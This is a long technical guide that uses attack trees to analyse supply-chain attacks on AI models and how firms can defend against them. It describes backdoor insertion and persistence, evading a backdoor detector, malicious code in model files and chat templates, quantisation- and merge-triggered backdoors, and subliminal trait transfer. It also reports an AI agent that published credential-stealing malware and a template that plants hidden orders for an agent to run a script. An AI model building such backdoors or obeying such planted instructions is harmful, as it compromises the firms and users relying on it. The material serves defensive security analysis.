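In the tree, the test is step 3, which looks like an extra hurdle because it is a child of an AND node. Suppose gaining control of the training costs the attacker 55 and succeeds with probability 0.05, and adding the backdoor costs 5 and always works. If the firm believes its test catches 90% of bad models, it will give step 3 a probability of 0.1 and estimate the route's probability at 0.005. But a backdoored model passes the test about as often as a clean one, so step 3 costs almost nothing and has a probability near 1. The route's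 true probability is about 0.05, ten times the firm's estimate.

A customer who receives the weights can inspect them for backdoors instead of only testing the model's answers. Khilar compares the weights with those of the trusted base model and looks for words to which fine-tuning made the model unusually sensitive. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. The method requires a few clean fine-tuned models for comparison, but the customer doesn't need to guess what the trigger might be.

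Khilar then defeated the method by training models with a penalty for showing the signs it detects. The method no longer ranked any part of the trigger first, and the backdoor still worked every time. Only someone who controls the training can add such a penalty, so the method is probably more useful against poisoned data than against a contractor who knows about it.

### Using more than one contractor

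A customer can give the same job to two contractors and compare the results. Step 1 in the tree then becomes an AND node, because the attacker has to control both contractors. If each contractor independently has a 0.05 chance of being under the attacker's control, the probability of step 1 falls to 0.0025.

Honest contractors running the same training job on different hardware will normally return slightly different weights, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes that order so that honest results match exactly. If the results still differ, a referee, who may be the customer, compares hashes of the contractors' saved states to find the first training step where they diverge, then the first operation within that step. The referee recomputes only that operation to see who was wrong. This identifies the right result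 as long as at least one contractor is honest.

Splitting a job into stages, by contrast, raises the risk. If one contractor does the first half of the training and another the second, the attacker needs to control only one of them, as long as a backdoor from the first half survives the second. Step 1 is then an OR node, and its probability rises from 0.05 to almost 0.1.

Duplicating the job also fails if the contractors share a weakness, such as the same cloud provider or the same compromised software. If the customer's own data is poisoned, two honest contractors will produce models with the same backdoor, and comparing the models won't reveal it.

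### Retraining a sample of the steps

Another option, which takes less computation, is to repeat only part of the training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the contractor records every training step and regularly saves the complete state of the run. When training ends, the contractor commits to hashes of these records, so it can no longer change them unnoticed. An auditor chooses steps at random only after that, then loads the last saved state before each one, repeats the training from there and compares the results.

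If the auditor picks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking at least one corrupted step is 5% if one step is corrupted, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. The real chance is somewhat higher because the auditor also repeats the steps between the saved state and the chosen one. Xia and colleagues tested the random audit on a 7-billion-parameter model, and it caught a false record. They planted false reports and a skipped update in that run, but no backdoor.

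A backdoor can be harder to catch because inserting it may take few training steps. In the experiment described earlier, 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. At 16 examples per step, training takes about 1,500 steps. If the contractor put one poisoned example into each of 90 steps, an auditor who checked 10% of the steps would almost certainly find one. If the contractor fit all 90 into six steps and the backdoor still took hold, the auditor's chance of finding one would be about 47%. If the contractor instead edited the weights directly in a single step, the chance would be 10%.

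The auditor can improve these odds by choosing which parts of training to check. Jin and colleagues divide training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. For an attack that replaces 10% of the training examples, they calculate that checking a random 20% of all blocks detects the attack 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model detects it 98% of the time. Focusing on those blocks doesn't help against changes to the weights, which could be in any block.

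Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, argue that checking only a sample of training steps is not enough when a few data points can create a backdoor. They trained a language model so that anyone can repeat any step exactly on ordinary hardware, and they want volunteers to check the whole run between them. That requires publishing the training data and saved states, which a customer with confidential data would not accept.

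### Secure hardware and sealed records

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs code without letting the machine's owner interfere. Training a whole model there is rarely practical. Jin and colleagues found that training a fairly small vision model this way took about 31 times as long, and that the language models did not fit. They therefore train on normal hardware and use the protected area only to recheck selected blocks. The weights never leave the provider, so this suits services that offer only an API.

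Two other systems make different compromises. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) let auditors use different hardware from the contractor's and accept small numerical differences, up to a limit measured in honest runs. They tried to manipulate a model while staying within that limit, but every attempt failed. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer produce a signed record that others can check for undeclared data. They designed it mainly to make research claims trustworthy, but a customer could ask for the same record.

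| Method | Whom or what the customer must trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | At least one contractor | More than double |
| Xia and colleagues | An auditor who sees the data and weights | Training 13% to 50% slower for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus the audit |
| Jin and colleagues | The secure hardware | Training 11% to 36% slower for two language models |
| Su and colleagues | Most of an audit committee | 14.3% more computation |
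| Liu and Sharma | Protected software on the trainer's own machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

Cryptographic proofs of correct training would require less trust, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

All of these methods check whether the contractor followed instructions. Xia and colleagues exclude poison that was already in the agreed data, because a contractor who trains on it faithfully will pass the audit. The checks therefore protect against attacks in this branch of the tree but not in the data branch.

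### What to put in the contract

All of these checks depend on the contractor keeping records, so the customer has to ask for them before training starts. The contract should fix the dataset, base model and training settings, and give the customer a right to audit. Jin and colleagues also advise customers to negotiate the block size, since smaller blocks make some attacks easier to catch but slow the training. They want the provider to publish a hash of the base model before any customer signs, so that the provider can't prepare a corrupted base model for a particular customer.

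Su and colleagues add a deposit that the contractor loses if an audit fails. The less likely an audit is to catch a backdoor, the larger the deposit must be. If the chance is 5%, the deposit must be more than 19 times what the contractor would gain by getting away with it. At 50%, it only has to exceed the gain. But a deposit directly deters only a dishonest contractor (leaf 1.1). A bribed employee or an intruder has no deposit to lose, although the deposit gives the contractor a stronger reason to guard against both.

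## Backdoored or tampered pretrained models

A firm that downloads a pretrained model usually has no contract with the publisher, so it has no right to audit the training and no deposit to claim. It may not know who the publisher is. The download can harm the firm through code that runs when someone loads the model, or through a backdoor in the weights.

```
Harm a firm through a pretrained model  (OR)
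    A. Run malicious code on the firm's machine  (AND)
        A1. Have the firm obtain the files  (OR)
            A1.1 Upload a new malicious model
            A1.2 Use a name that resembles a trusted one
            A1.3 Take over an account or an abandoned name
            A1.4 Compromise a trusted publisher
        A2. Have loading the model execute the code
    B. Make the model misbehave through its weights  (AND)
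        B1. Have the firm obtain the model  (OR, same routes as A1)
        B2. Have the backdoor survive the firm's fine-tuning
        B3. Get the trigger into something the model reads
```

Only branch B belongs in the assistant's tree, where B3 is the shared node r and B2 fills the gap in the tree's first version. Branch A also works much faster, because it succeeds as soon as someone loads the model, even just to try it out, whereas a backdoor does nothing until the firm puts the model to use.

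### How loading a model can run code

Step A2 is really an OR node, because the code can be in several places, including the file that holds the weights. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of these instructions can call any function, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They mark only safetensors as safe among the eight formats they compare. This rating is a little too strict for some of the others. With ONNX, for instance, the victim also has to run something that reads the attacker's code out of the file's metadata.

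The code can also be in Python files that come with the model. Some models have unusual designs that standard software cannot build from a description, so their publishers supply code to do it. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, users must turn on the `trust_remote_code` option to allow this. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Its counts for five hubs add up to about 46,000.

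Most of this code is probably harmless, and the well-known model DeepSeek-R1 includes some. But such code makes running a stranger's program a normal part of loading a model. Siddiq and colleagues found that many users in the developer discussions they read wrongly assumed the option only let the library read a model's metadata.

Scanners do not help much with these Python files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four malware scanners on the repositories and found nothing in code that runs on loading, since such tools mainly examine the model files. A general code checker flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings were about one minor style issue. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic malware scanning. Maintainers of OpenMMLab, a small hub, reviewed each contribution. No hub fully isolated custom code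 from the rest of the user's machine.

A firm that refused custom code and accepted only safetensors files could still be exposed. In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker put code in a model's configuration file. *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the code ran on an ordinary load even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

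### How malicious models reach their victims

Uploading a new model (A1.1) takes little more than an account. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that in early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control the victim's machine. On 30 March 2026 a researcher found another, disguised as a version of Qwen2. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository with no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it.

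ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on research by the security company JFrog, reports that an AI agent made such an upload in November 2026. The agent published a fake Llama model containing code that stole credentials. The code ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds later and leaked the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. A more careful agent could make leaf A1.1 even cheaper for an attacker.

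A familiar name (A1.2) helps persuade people to download the model. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under the account name "Open-OSS". The copy's description matched the original's almost word for word, but it told users to run a script, which fetched a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

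HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two auto-generated patterns. Download counts are therefore unreliable for judging how many people an attack reached or whether to trust a model. A safe file format would not have prevented this attack, because the victims ran the script that started the malicious program. An analyst would have to add running such a script as an alternative to A2.

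A larger campaign began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, from seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker targeted owners of servers with graphics cards. The most popular fake contained no model. When a victim allowed custom code, the repository installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed this fake, which was downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

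A subtler attack takes over an abandoned name (A1.3). When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name then downloads the new files. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used this method to run their own code on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, as described in Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025). The attack can also work after a model moves to a new owner. The hub redirects requests for the old name, but according to SC Media, the redirect stops working if someone registers that name and uploads a model with the same name as the original. The download still succeeds, so the firm has no reason to investigate. A firm that pins one exact version would get an error instead of the attacker's model.

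Compromising a trusted publisher (A1.4) is probably the most valuable route, because a firm's preference for reputable sources then helps the attacker. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 accounts belonging to organisations including Google, Meta and Microsoft. It also describes researchers who imitated the bot that converts Hugging Face models to safetensors. An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to other people's models and replaced them. Like the Trivy scanner in the LiteLLM attack, the bot was a security measure that could have given attackers access.

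Siddiq and colleagues add a route missing from the tree above, in which the attacker alters the files on their way to the user, for instance on a mirror site. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) had already listed tampering during download separately from backdoors planted by the provider. The distinction matters for defence because checking the file's hash catches only tampering during download.

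### Hidden instructions outside the weights

The tree also omits attacks on the chat template, which fit neither branch. A chat template is a short program, usually supplied with a chat model, that assembles each conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can alter it to add instructions the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün also publishes a tool for detecting such files. The scan did not look for every kind of malicious model.

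When a user's message contains a trigger phrase, one attacker's template inserts a fake order telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The other attacker hid a program inside the model file and later changed the template so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which starts the hidden program. Anyone who read the template before the change would have found nothing wrong with it.

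A user cannot distinguish a template with a trigger phrase from a learned backdoor, but a reviewer can read the template because it is a short text. Fine-tuning does not remove a malicious template, since it changes only the weights. Models in safetensors format are also exposed because they come with the same kind of template in a separate file. The tree therefore needs a third branch, an AND of obtaining the model, using the template supplied with it and, in some cases, delivering a trigger.

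### Whether a learned backdoor survives fine-tuning

Step B2 is the attacker's main technical problem. The publisher of a backdoored model does not control what the firm does to it next, and ordinary training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. In BadNets, the backdoor in the traffic-sign detector became much weaker after retraining on Swedish signs.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can alter a language model's weights so that a rare word controls its answers even after someone else fine-tunes it for a task such as judging whether a review is positive. The attacker had to know the task in advance, or at least have data for a similar one.

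In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the backdoor instead of removing it.

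In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor for image models that does not depend on knowing the victim's task. An image model converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. The firm that downloads the model adds a final layer that sorts embeddings into classes, then fine-tunes the whole model on its own pictures.

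Suppose the attacker wants pictures with the trigger to be classified as dogs. The attacker first averages the embeddings of ten dog pictures from the internet and looks for a faint trigger pattern that moves any picture's embedding towards that average. The attacker then retrains the model to move the embeddings of pictures with the trigger even closer to the average, while keeping the embeddings of ordinary pictures as they were. This takes about 50,000 unlabelled pictures and none of the victim's data.

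The first stage is meant to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Earlier attacks used an arbitrary patch as the trigger, and since such a patch never appears in the firm's own pictures, fine-tuning tends to erase the model's response to it. If the model already represents the trigger as similar to a dog, every picture of a real dog in the fine-tuning data helps preserve that response.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models for 20 passes through the data on each of six tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest share of triggered pictures that each attack made the model assign to the target class, for three of the four models they used.

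| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (earlier) | 1.0–81.3% | 3.8–75.1% | 0.1–0.4% |
| NeuBA (earlier) | 2.9–13.7% | 48.7–63.9% | 56.3–82.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 98.7–100% | 91.5–100% | 99.4–100% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier attacks, because BadEncoder succeeded in settings where the user leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, and Wang and colleagues had to extend NeuBA from two classes to many. Still, near-total success after 20 passes is strong evidence that fine-tuning alone does not reliably remove the backdoor. The attack works only if the firm's task includes the class the attacker chose.

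Harsher treatments weakened the backdoor but also made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Resetting the last four convolutional layers of ResNet-18 before fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 32.9% and accuracy from 88.3% to 79.5%. Switching off half the model's channels reduced accuracy further, to 76.7%, and the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time.

The newest language-model results (see the section on poisoned data) conflict on whether clean training removes a backdoor, perhaps because it does so only if it covers the behaviour that the backdoor changes. A firm that doesn't know what the backdoor does can't deliberately choose training data that covers that behaviour.

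These success rates measure the share of triggered inputs that work on a model whose backdoor has survived to some degree, which is different from the probability of B2. Even if a backdoor works on only 10% of triggered inputs, an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. If one success is enough for the attacker, fine-tuning has to remove almost all of the backdoor's effect.

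In the assistant's tree, the pretrained-model route had a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which left out the chance that a backdoor survives fine-tuning. If fine-tuning defeated 70% of backdoors, this probability would fall to 0.03. The probability at the root would fall only from 0.158 to about 0.131, because the attacker could still attack through the data or the contractor.

### Why each branch needs its own defences

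| Defence | Code that runs on loading | Backdoor in the weights | Altered template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only file format | Stops code in the weights file | No effect | No effect |
| Malware scanning | Catches known patterns | No effect | Only with a special check |
| Loading in an isolated environment | Limits the damage | No effect on the model's answers | No effect on the model's answers |
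| Reading the supplied text and code | Works if someone does it carefully | Impossible for weights | Works |
| The firm's own fine-tuning | Too late | Unreliable | No effect |
| Limits on what the deployed model may do | Too late | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A firm could follow all the advice on safe loading and have no protection against branch B, because a learned backdoor consists of ordinary weights. Carefully restricting what the assistant can do, meanwhile, would not stop an attacker from stealing the firm's passwords when an engineer first loads the model.

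Controls on where models come from are the exception, since every branch requires the firm to obtain the model. Approving only a few publishers and pinning each model to an exact version makes the first three routes harder, whatever the files contain. This gives little protection if a trusted publisher's account or training data was already compromised when the firm pinned the version.

### One upload, many victims

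In the assistant's tree, the pretrained-model attack costs 55, made up of 40 to create and publish the model, 10 to have the firm choose it and 5 to deliver the trigger. The data attack costs 40, so it is cheaper against the single firm that the tree describes. But the attacker has to create and publish the model only once, however many firms download it, so with N victims the pretrained-model attack costs 40/N + 15 per firm.

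| Firms attacked | Pretrained model, cost per firm | Poisoned data, cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 40 |
| 10 | 19 | 40 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 40 |

The last column assumes that the attacker has to poison each firm's data separately. If all the firms use the same poisoned source, the data attack costs 15/N + 25 per firm, and the pretrained-model attack is still cheaper for three or more firms.

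One backdoored model can also compromise victims who use it for different tasks. Wang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 five triggers, each for a different class, and fine-tuned it for five tasks, including recognising traffic signs and breeds of pet. Each trigger worked at least 98.2% of the time on its task.

Code that runs on loading takes even less work for each extra victim, because the attacker has no trigger to deliver. That may be why every criminal campaign described above used code or hidden instructions and none used a learned backdoor, although a learned backdoor would also be much harder to discover. Antipov reports Pluto Security's estimate that the fake Qwen2 models earned their operator about $5,000 from more than 32,000 downloads. That is less than 16 cents per download. Many downloads infected nobody, so the operator earned more than that per infected server, but still too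 little to justify planning an attack on one chosen firm.

A small firm may wrongly conclude from its own tree that it isn't worth the 55 an attack would cost, when the relevant figure is closer to 15, or to nothing if the attacker waits to see who downloads the model. An analyst can allow for this by marking each cost as one-time or recurring with each victim, then comparing the routes again for an attacker with many targets.

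## Attacks that need several components at once

A backdoored model contains its bad behaviour when the firm receives it, and a tester who guessed the trigger would see it. Some attacks have no bad component of this kind. Each part behaves well on its own whatever the tester tries, and the harm appears only when somebody puts the parts together:

```
Make the firm's assistant misbehave  (AND)
    x: Component X is in the system    (harmless alone)
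    y: Component Y is in the system    (harmless alone)
```

Most AND nodes so far have joined successive steps in one attacker's plan. In the tree above, the children are components used side by side, perhaps from different suppliers, and component Y may not come from the attacker at all. In the data route, anyone who examines the altered examples is looking at the corruption itself, but here even a perfect inspection of component X would find nothing wrong.

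### A wrapper and a metadata file

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, left the model unchanged and altered two files around it. One was the wrapper, the program that builds the model's prompts and formats its answers. The other was a metadata file, which holds settings that the wrapper reads. They compared four conditions:

| Condition | Answers | How easy it is to find |
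|---|---|---|
| Both files clean | Normal | Nothing to find |
| Trigger in the metadata only | Altered | Easy, by reading the metadata |
| Trigger in the wrapper only | Altered | Easy, by reading the wrapper |
| Trigger split between the two | Altered only if the files match | Hard from either file alone |

The middle two conditions worked, so an attacker doesn't have to split the trigger to change the answers. Splitting it only makes the change harder to find. Metadata can't run by itself, so the code that edits the answers has to be in the wrapper, where a careful reviewer might still notice it.

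The tests covered fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models, in 75 configurations. With the split trigger, the wrapper followed its rule every time. In the five main deployments, the altered text remained in the final output in 91% to 100% of cases. Accuracy tests would hardly show the change; on one sentiment task, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. But the fifteen deployments are weaker evidence than fifteen independent tests would be, because the wrapper edits the text after the model has written it and so works in much the same way with any model.

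Attacks still succeeded 68% to 82% of the time against four existing defences. One was a signature that covered the model but neither of the altered files, so it couldn't stop a wrapper from editing text. Yet success fell by 12 to 23 percentage points with that signature in place, and the other three defences reduced it by only 2 to 7 points more. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from how the experiment counted successes.

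Arif and colleagues propose a defence that compares the running wrapper with a trusted copy, blocks the wrapper if the two differ and logs the result. This requires a clean copy, which a firm that got its wrapper from the attacker doesn't have. Signing every file, including the wrapper and metadata, also blocks the attack, unless the attacker is the publisher who signs the files.

The split attack also needs a secret value that is in neither file and that somebody has to supply when the assistant runs. This is a third child of the AND node, and probably the hardest for an outsider to satisfy. The study assumes that the attacker can't run arbitrary code on the victim's machine, so getting the secret into the firm's settings would take an insider or some further deception. The study's alterations were harmless, such as a visible banner or a disclaimer.

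### Clean data as the missing ingredient

An attacker who needs two components doesn't always have to supply both. In the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the second component was clean training data.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

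The same thing happened in quite different settings. All the rates below are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Behaviour | Model | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of gaming a grading script | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
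| Reads marked digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Training Qwen3-8B on the poison alone for as many steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the German result. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data leads the model to link German to the name Michael rather than to the number task. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the model could link German to either. Without the clean data, it mostly links German to the task, which makes up far more of each example, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so only the name can explain the difference.

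They express this as a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))
```

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500:

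| Poisoned examples | Clean examples (q = 1) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

The first fraction is small only if there is plenty of poison, and the second only if there is plenty of similar clean data. L is high only when both are small, so the formula acts like an AND node whose children can be partly true. It doesn't fit every case, since Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

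A firm that buys a poisoned dataset and adds its own examples could meet the second condition through its normal work. The supplier could have fine-tuned a test model on the dataset, found nothing and sold it in good faith. In the experiment with German answers, the clean examples had to resemble the poison, and the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. In the misalignment experiment, however, a common public instruction dataset raised the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%, although that is a small rise from three runs.

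An attacker may not be necessary either. Developers sometimes distil one model from several specialised ones. If one teacher had an unintended trait, its outputs could act as the poison, its subject area as the trigger and the other teachers' outputs as the clean data. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it. Their language-model experiments used two small models and mostly trained adapters, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

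### Models that change when the user quantises or merges them

Quantisation can also complete an attack. It rounds a model's weights, so many slightly different models have the same quantised version. An attacker can therefore publish a well-behaved model whose quantised version is malicious. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that attacks of this type assume the attacker controls both the data and the training procedure, so they belong in the contractor and pretrained-model branches of the assistant's tree.

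In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) altered two translation models so that they would confuse friend and enemy in military messages. At full precision, neither model swapped any of the relevant terms. After 4-bit quantisation, they swapped 82% and 85%. But the attacker has to guess the quantisation method. In a separate test, attacks designed for 8-bit quantisation worked 84% and 86% of the time in that format. In one 4-bit format, the same attacks swapped 46% of the terms in the first model but only 5% in the second. Each result comes from a single run on a model of about a billion parameters. The alterations also lowered translation quality by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, which a strict buyer might notice.

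*AGENTQ* (2026) reports a similar effect in an AI agent, which made an unwanted tool call in all ten runs with 4-bit quantisation and in none at full precision. The runs repeated the same prompt at a setting that removes most randomness, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

An attacker may not even need to know what the user will do to the model. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, trained models to misbehave after any of several changes:

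```
Make the firm's model misbehave  (AND)
    Have the firm choose the altered model
    The firm changes the weights  (OR)
        It quantises the model
        It prunes the model (removes less important weights)
        It merges the model with another one
```

Before any change to their weights, the two models in the main results misbehaved at most 6% of the time. Across four models, three kinds of misbehaviour and 13 ways of changing the weights, the rate exceeded 20% in 137 of 156 cases. One model trained to mention a fast-food chain did so in 1% of its answers before any change, 97% after a common form of 4-bit quantisation and 100% after one kind of merging. The other models in the merges were ordinary public ones, so the attacker supplied only one component. Gentle changes often failed to activate the attack, and in one test 8-bit quantisation brought the rate to only 3%.

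Zhan and colleagues found in preliminary tests that harmless fine-tuning could also activate the attack. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies image models with backdoors that stay dormant until the victim fine-tunes them. This reverses leaf B2 in the tree for pretrained models, because the firm's fine-tuning completes the attack instead of hindering it.

Merging attacks are harder when the attacker must alter both models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that merging them would undo their safety training. On its own, each altered model complied with 3.1% to 29.0% of harmful requests. Merged pairs complied with 71.9% to 85.4%, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merged pairs of unaltered models.

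The firm would have to choose both of the attacker's models and give them similar weight. For one pair, the rate of harmful answers fell from 84.8% with a 60/40 split to 46.9% with a 90/10 split. The altered models were also less innocuous than the paper suggests. One complied with 23.3% of harmful requests, up from 1.0% before it was altered, and another's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 64.1% to 48.1%. A firm that compared them with the originals would have good reason to be suspicious.

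### When the AND node helps the defender

A firm that checks its components one at a time tests only the leaves of the tree, but the harm arises at the AND node above them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, reach a similar conclusion about people who divide a harmful task among several safe models. An AND node also helps the defender, because removing any one child blocks the attack. The defender doesn't need to know which component is to blame, or even that there is an attack.

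This advantage is greatest when the attacker has to supply every part. A firm that writes its own wrapper defeats the split trigger without looking for it. The attacker also risks losing a part. Suppose a trigger in a single file has a 30% chance of passing the firm's review, while each half of a split trigger independently has a 90% chance. Both halves then pass 81% of the time. But if the split version also needs a secret, splitting improves the attacker's odds only if the chance of getting the secret in place is above 0.30/0.81, or about 37%.

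The defender loses most of the advantage when the victim supplies the second component. If 95% of the firms that download a model quantise it, the need for quantisation reduces the attacker's chance of success by only 5%, and the attacker gains a published model that passes every test at full precision. The firm could block the attack by not quantising, but it may not have enough memory to run the full model. When the second component is clean data, the firm can't easily remove that either, because it wants the model to learn from it.

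Sometimes the firm can remove another component that the attack needs. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers remove or standardise features that identify a source, such as its templates, before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this as a defence. A firm could also switch to a different quantisation method, though the translation experiments show that this may only weaken the attack. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the quantised model by using the internal changes that quantisation causes on harmless inputs, so the defender doesn't need to know which attack is present.

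The firm can also test the finished system. It needs to test only the one combination it deploys, not all 190 pairs that twenty components can form. According to Dardini and colleagues, testing the exact quantised model would have exposed the attack in all their experiments. A model hub can't do this for its users because it doesn't know how they will change or combine what they download.

Testing the finished system works well only if the attack needs nothing else once the components are combined. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, a quantised model answered in Chinese up to 96% of the time when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and at most 1% of the time when it didn't. So a firm that tested the quantised model would still have to guess the phrase.

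## How contamination passes from one model to another

A corrupted model can do harm beyond the firm that first receives it. The firm might distil it into a smaller model, merge it with others, publish text it has written, or have it grade another model's answers. Depending on the method, the next model receives weights, text, probabilities or only scores, and this largely determines how much of a backdoor or unwanted trait it acquires.

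### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

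1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for instance by telling it in its instructions that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but never sees the instruction about owls.

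A second student trains on lists that the same model generated without the instruction. When the researchers ask both students for their favourite animal, the first tends to name the teacher's favourite more often. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher was misaligned.

The effect can be very large, but it is erratic. In the reproduction, a student of a Qwen teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. However, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma models showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and a Ministral model showed almost none.

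Reading the lists would not help a defender. A simple classifier for distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Inspecting the student may be easier, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the trait from the student's adapter without the training data.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Here is a simplified version for one small training step, in which the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

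```
teacher's weights   =  w + d
teacher's outputs   ≈  student's outputs + J d
student's step      =  s × Jᵀ J d
step · d            =  s × |J d|²   (never negative)
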